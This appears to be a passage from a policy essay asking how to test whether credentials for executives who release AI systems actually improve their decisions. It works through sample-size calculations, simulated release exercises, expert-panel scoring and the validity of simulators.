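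Legislatures can make this worse by writing standards into law. Sharma describes American states that put medical guidelines into statutes, where they were bound to become outdated and injured patients could not challenge them as too low. Britain, by contrast, is moving the details of its financial regime from legislation into the regulators' rulebooks, which are easier to change. Some firms in the consultation worried that frequent changes would create costs.

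Regulators don't always find the obvious remedy, compulsory refresher courses, worthwhile. *Unpicking the FCA's decision to scrap CPD requirements* (Connell, 2026) discusses the Financial Conduct Authority's decision to drop a requirement for continuing professional development. Connell is policy director of the Chartered Insurance Institute, a professional body, so he has a stake in the subject, as do the firms that pay for the courses.

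Some knowledge stays useful long after a syllabus is out of date. The reasoning that shows why 40 right answers in Spanish are weak evidence is centuries old, and it will apply to whatever system replaces the chatbot. An exam could concentrate on skills like that and leave the rest to a briefing before each release, in which someone outside the product team tells the signatory what the testers tried, what failed, and what nobody had time to test.

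## How could one test whether an AI credential works?

Researchers could give executives with and without an AI credential the same realistic, simulated release decision and compare their choices. A few hundred people per group would be enough. Comparing the number of serious incidents at their companies would require tens of thousands of yearly company records because such incidents are so rare. But people may act differently at work than in a simulation, and studies of doctors and nuclear operators suggest that they often do.

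### Why counting incidents seldom works

Frank counted 1,080 data breaches in 70,606 firm-years, or 1.53% a year. If a credential cut this rate by a fifth, it would fall to 1.224%.

To tell such a drop from luck, researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there, and want an 80% chance (80% "power") of detecting one that is. A standard formula, which *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* used to plan how many medicine samples to test, gives the number needed in each group:

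n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two breach rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and 80% targets. The square of their sum is 7.84.

The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance. For the uncredentialed group, 0.0153 × 0.9847 is 0.01507. For the credentialed group, 0.01224 × 0.98776 is 0.01209. Their sum is 0.02716, and multiplying by 7.84 gives 0.2129. Dividing that by the square of the difference between the rates (0.00306² = 0.0000093636) gives about 22,700 firm-years in each group. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide to such calculations, gives about 22,770.

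The two groups together would need nearly two-thirds as many firm-years as Frank collected over 18 years, and half of those firms would need a credentialed executive. The actual requirement is higher, because ten years of records from one firm contain less information than one year from each of ten firms.

A cut of a fifth is also optimistic. The gap in patient deaths between high-scoring and low-scoring hospital doctors is about 8%. If a credential cut breaches by only that much, a study would need about 151,000 firm-years in each group to detect the difference. A small study that found no difference in incidents would therefore be almost no evidence against the credential. Even if the credential cut the breach rate by a fifth, one would expect about 15 breaches without it and 12 with it in a study with 1,000 firm-years in each group.

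When serious outcomes are too rare to compare, researchers can count more common ones. Dube, MacArthur and Shah (2023), in *A Cognitive View of Policing*, randomly chose which of 2,070 Chicago police officers received 16 hours of training in looking for other explanations of what they saw. Officers used lethal force only 20 times in the following year, too few to show whether the training affected it. But over four months, trained officers used non-lethal force 23% less and made 23% fewer arrests for minor offences such as disorderly conduct. The effects seemed to fade later in the year.

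Dube and colleagues also checked whether trained officers were doing less police work, and found that they were as active as before. A study of executives would need a similar check. If it counted only how often they restricted a release or ordered more tests, an executive who held back every product would score well on both measures without having assessed any of them.

### A simulated release decision

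In the simulated exercise, an executive could receive an inbox containing the test report on the medicines chatbot, a message from sales about the promised launch date, and some routine business. She could question a member of the test team before deciding whether to release the chatbot, restrict it or hold it back.

If 50% of uncredentialed executives and 60% of credentialed ones make the sound choice, the same formula gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.10² = 384.2, so each group needs 385 people. That is about a sixtieth of the number needed to compare breaches, mainly because the gap between the groups is ten percentage points instead of a third of a point.

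Experiments of this kind are cheap to run. *Think First, Verify Always* (2025) describes one with 151 American adults, about half of whom were randomly assigned a three-minute lesson on AI-related threats. Participants then faced scenarios such as a possible AI-written phishing email or an urgent decision based on AI-generated information. The experiment tested only the lesson's immediate effect, but a credential's effect would have to last, because an executive might not face a hard release decision until a year after her exam.

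The simulated exercise would show whether she notices that 40 Spanish questions are too few and asks for more before deciding. It would not show whether her real test team would have told her about the three missed warnings, whether her company would accept a delay, or what she would do with her own bonus at stake. Handing someone a test report also hints that something is wrong with it, as mentioning security did for the software developers, so the inbox should contain other business too.

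### Who decides what the sound choice was?

Experts could reasonably disagree about the chatbot. One might release it only to pharmacists, while another might hold it back until the team had tested it properly in Spanish.

Researchers could instead use the history of a real system and treat the choice that would have prevented the harm as the sound one. But this would penalize an executive who took a sensible risk that turned out badly.

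Medical schools often settle such questions by polling experts. In a script concordance test, students read about an uncertain case and a proposed diagnosis or treatment, then receive a new fact. They rate how much the fact strengthens or weakens the proposal, from −2 to +2, and earn points for agreeing with a panel of experts. *Pain Management in Older Adults* describes a test whose answer key came from 13 geriatricians, and notes that the scores measure agreement with expert opinion, not with an outside standard.

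The choice of panel affects scores. In *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, 985 French students answered the same 30 questions. Their median score was 69.1 when scored against a panel of 20 doctors in training, 67.1 against 20 less experienced physicians, and 65.4 against 20 experienced ones.

Changing the panel that sets the test's answers would not affect the comparison between credentialed and uncredentialed executives if it moved everyone's score by the same amount. A panel of people who teach the credential would be a bigger problem, because credentialed executives would score well for having learned the panel's opinions. The panel should include people with no connection to the course, such as pharmacists and accident investigators, and it should decide its answers before anyone takes the test.

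Test-takers can also exploit the scoring. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* found that students could inflate their scores by answering 0, the neutral response, to every question. An executive could do the equivalent by holding back every system, which would earn full marks if all the test cases were dangerous. The exercise therefore needs safe systems too, and scoring that separates good judgement from caution.

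Signal detection theory offers one way to test a credential, because it measures a person's ability to tell dangerous systems from safe ones separately from her general readiness to block systems. Suppose each executive sees 20 dangerous systems and 20 safe ones. Ana blocks 16 of the dangerous systems and four of the safe ones, while Beth blocks 19 and 14. Beth looks better if we count only the dangerous systems. One measure of the ability to tell the two kinds apart is the logarithm of the odds of blocking a dangerous system minus the logarithm of the odds of blocking a safe one. This is ln(16/4) − ln(4/16), or 2.77, for Ana and ln(19/1) − ln(14/6), or 2.10, for Beth. Ana is better at telling the systems apart, and Beth blocks more of the dangerous ones because she is more cautious. A course that made executives like Ana decide like Beth would prevent some harm but also block many useful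 products.

### Do simulator results carry over to work?

In medicine, researchers look for five kinds of evidence that a test is valid. The content should match the job, and test-takers should respond to it as the designers intended. Answers to similar questions should be consistent, and scores should relate to other measures of the same ability. Using the test should also have good consequences.

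Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, checked the first four for an emergency medicine simulator. The doctors worked in American hospitals without specialist trauma centres, where they must quickly decide which injured patients to transfer to one. In the simulator, they had 45 minutes to deal with up to 36 patients, some of whom died if untreated. The researchers compared each doctor's decisions with the records of injured patients the same doctor had treated over roughly the previous three years. They judged both sets of decisions against surgeons' guidelines.

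Across all 38 doctors with usable records, skill at telling severe injuries from minor ones in the simulator did not correlate with the same skill at work. Among doctors who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year, the correlation was 0.46, but with so few doctors the true figure could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.76. Doctors who saw fewer such patients may have had too few cases on record to measure their skill. It would be similarly hard to measure the skill of an executive who approves three releases a year.

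The doctors' readiness to transfer patients in the simulator did not carry over to work. They transferred 84% of severely injured patients in the simulator, but at work the typical doctor saw nine such patients a year and transferred two. Mohan and colleagues suspect that simplifying the simulator made transfers too easy, and they don't think it can yet replace assessment at work. An executive may likewise find it easy to postpone an imaginary launch. If so, the exercise would be better at showing who can recognise a dangerous system than who will stop one.

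A few tests have a clearer link to real results. In 2008 the Australian state of Queensland added a video test of how well new drivers spot hazards to its licensing process. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash*, report that drivers who failed were 25% more likely to crash while driving in the following year (95% confidence interval 6% to 48%), after adjusting for age, sex and how much they drove. The pass mark was derived statistically, which may make the test look slightly more predictive than it is. Crashes are also common enough to count, unlike AI disasters.

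Nuclear plants use simulators to prepare operators for accidents they may never see. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, based its case for using simulators in licensing exams on experience in other industries, principles of testing, and the opinions of experts and users. *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* (Krois and Haas, 1985) describes an attempt to check simulator results against plant records. Experienced crews at one type of reactor responded six to seven times faster in the simulator than in real events. The plant records were poor, since operators often wrote times down afterwards and rounded them to the nearest minute, but crews in a simulator also expect an emergency.

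Shirley and Smidts, in *Bridging the Simulator Gap*, list other ways simulators distort behaviour. Some people become careless because nothing is real, and others follow every rule because an examiner is watching. People who expect a particular accident may ignore signs of a different one. Shirley and Smidts suggest giving operators a routine task to absorb them and keeping results anonymous. Both would be easy with executives, although an exam that leads to a credential can't be anonymous.

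Airlines check pilots in simulators, mostly on emergencies, and also on ordinary flights. In *Pilot experience and performance in an airline environment*, Todd and Thomas (2013) collected both kinds of result from three airlines. Every pilot was eventually rated proficient, and the only differences were in how many exceeded the standard. If almost everyone eventually passes an AI credential, researchers will likewise need scores, because a list of holders won't show differences in performance among them.

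### Four studies that could start now

If 770 executives apply for a course with 385 places, the provider can randomly choose who attends in spring and who waits until autumn. Both groups take the simulated exercise in summer. Since everyone applied, a difference between the groups can't come from who wanted the training. If a fifth of the spring group didn't attend, the expected gap would shrink from ten points to eight, and the study would need about 605 people per group.

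Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, used a similar design with about 200 officials entering Pakistan's elite civil service. Each official chose between a book on statistical evidence and a self-help book, and a lottery then decided which they would study in a workshop. By comparing officials who had made the same choice, the researchers could separate the effect of the training from differences between those who wanted it and those who didn't.

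About six months after receiving the books, the officials had to choose between treating schoolchildren for worms and building computer labs, a choice that similar officials had faced. After they read a summary of a trial that supported treatment, the share of statistics-trained officials who chose it rose from 40% to 80%. The other group did not respond this way. The test rewarded the attitude the course had taught, and it doesn't show that the officials' later policies worked better. It does show that powerful people will take part in such an experiment. Mehmood and colleagues could run theirs only because the pandemic moved the course online, since the training academy normally forbids random assignment.

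Researchers could compare people who scored just below and just above the AIGP exam's pass mark. Since both groups studied, the comparison would show the effect of holding the credential, such as overconfidence or more standing to object, but not the effect of studying. Candidates who fail can retake the exam, so researchers would have to group people by their first score and test them soon afterwards. The sample would also be small. If 5,000 people sat the exam and 8% scored within a few points of the mark, there would be only about 200 on each side.

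**Exam content.** The 2010 change to the American investment advisers' exam let researchers compare people who had prepared for different questions. A certifying body could set up a similar comparison by telling a random half of its candidates at registration that their exam will include flawed test reports. The simulated exercise would then show whether preparing for those questions improves decisions. Random assignment would also prevent candidates from choosing their preferred version, as some advisers may have done.

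**Staggered mandates.** The EU's AI literacy duty started for all companies on the same day, so there is no comparison group. The EU will require trained oversight for most high-risk AI systems eight months before it does for those built into regulated products. Researchers could compare how the two groups of companies change during those eight months, though a medical device maker may differ from a recruitment agency in many other ways. A government could run a better test by choosing at random which companies must comply first. It could make that choice before announcing the rule, to prevent a rush of appointments.

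### What data would researchers need?

Certifying bodies would have to release every candidate's scores, with the date, exam version and number of attempts, as well as records of renewals, suspensions and revocations. A public list of holders is not enough, because the pass-mark study also needs data on people who failed. An independent body could match names to employers and give researchers only anonymous records.

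Regulators would have to publish incidents by company and date, together with the number of releases, because ten incidents in 20 releases is a much higher rate than ten in 2,000. They could also require companies to keep a short file on each major launch, including those postponed or cancelled, recording who made the decision, what credentials she held, which test results she saw and what she decided. Without files on the postponed and cancelled launches, a researcher would see an executive's mistakes but none of the harm she prevented.
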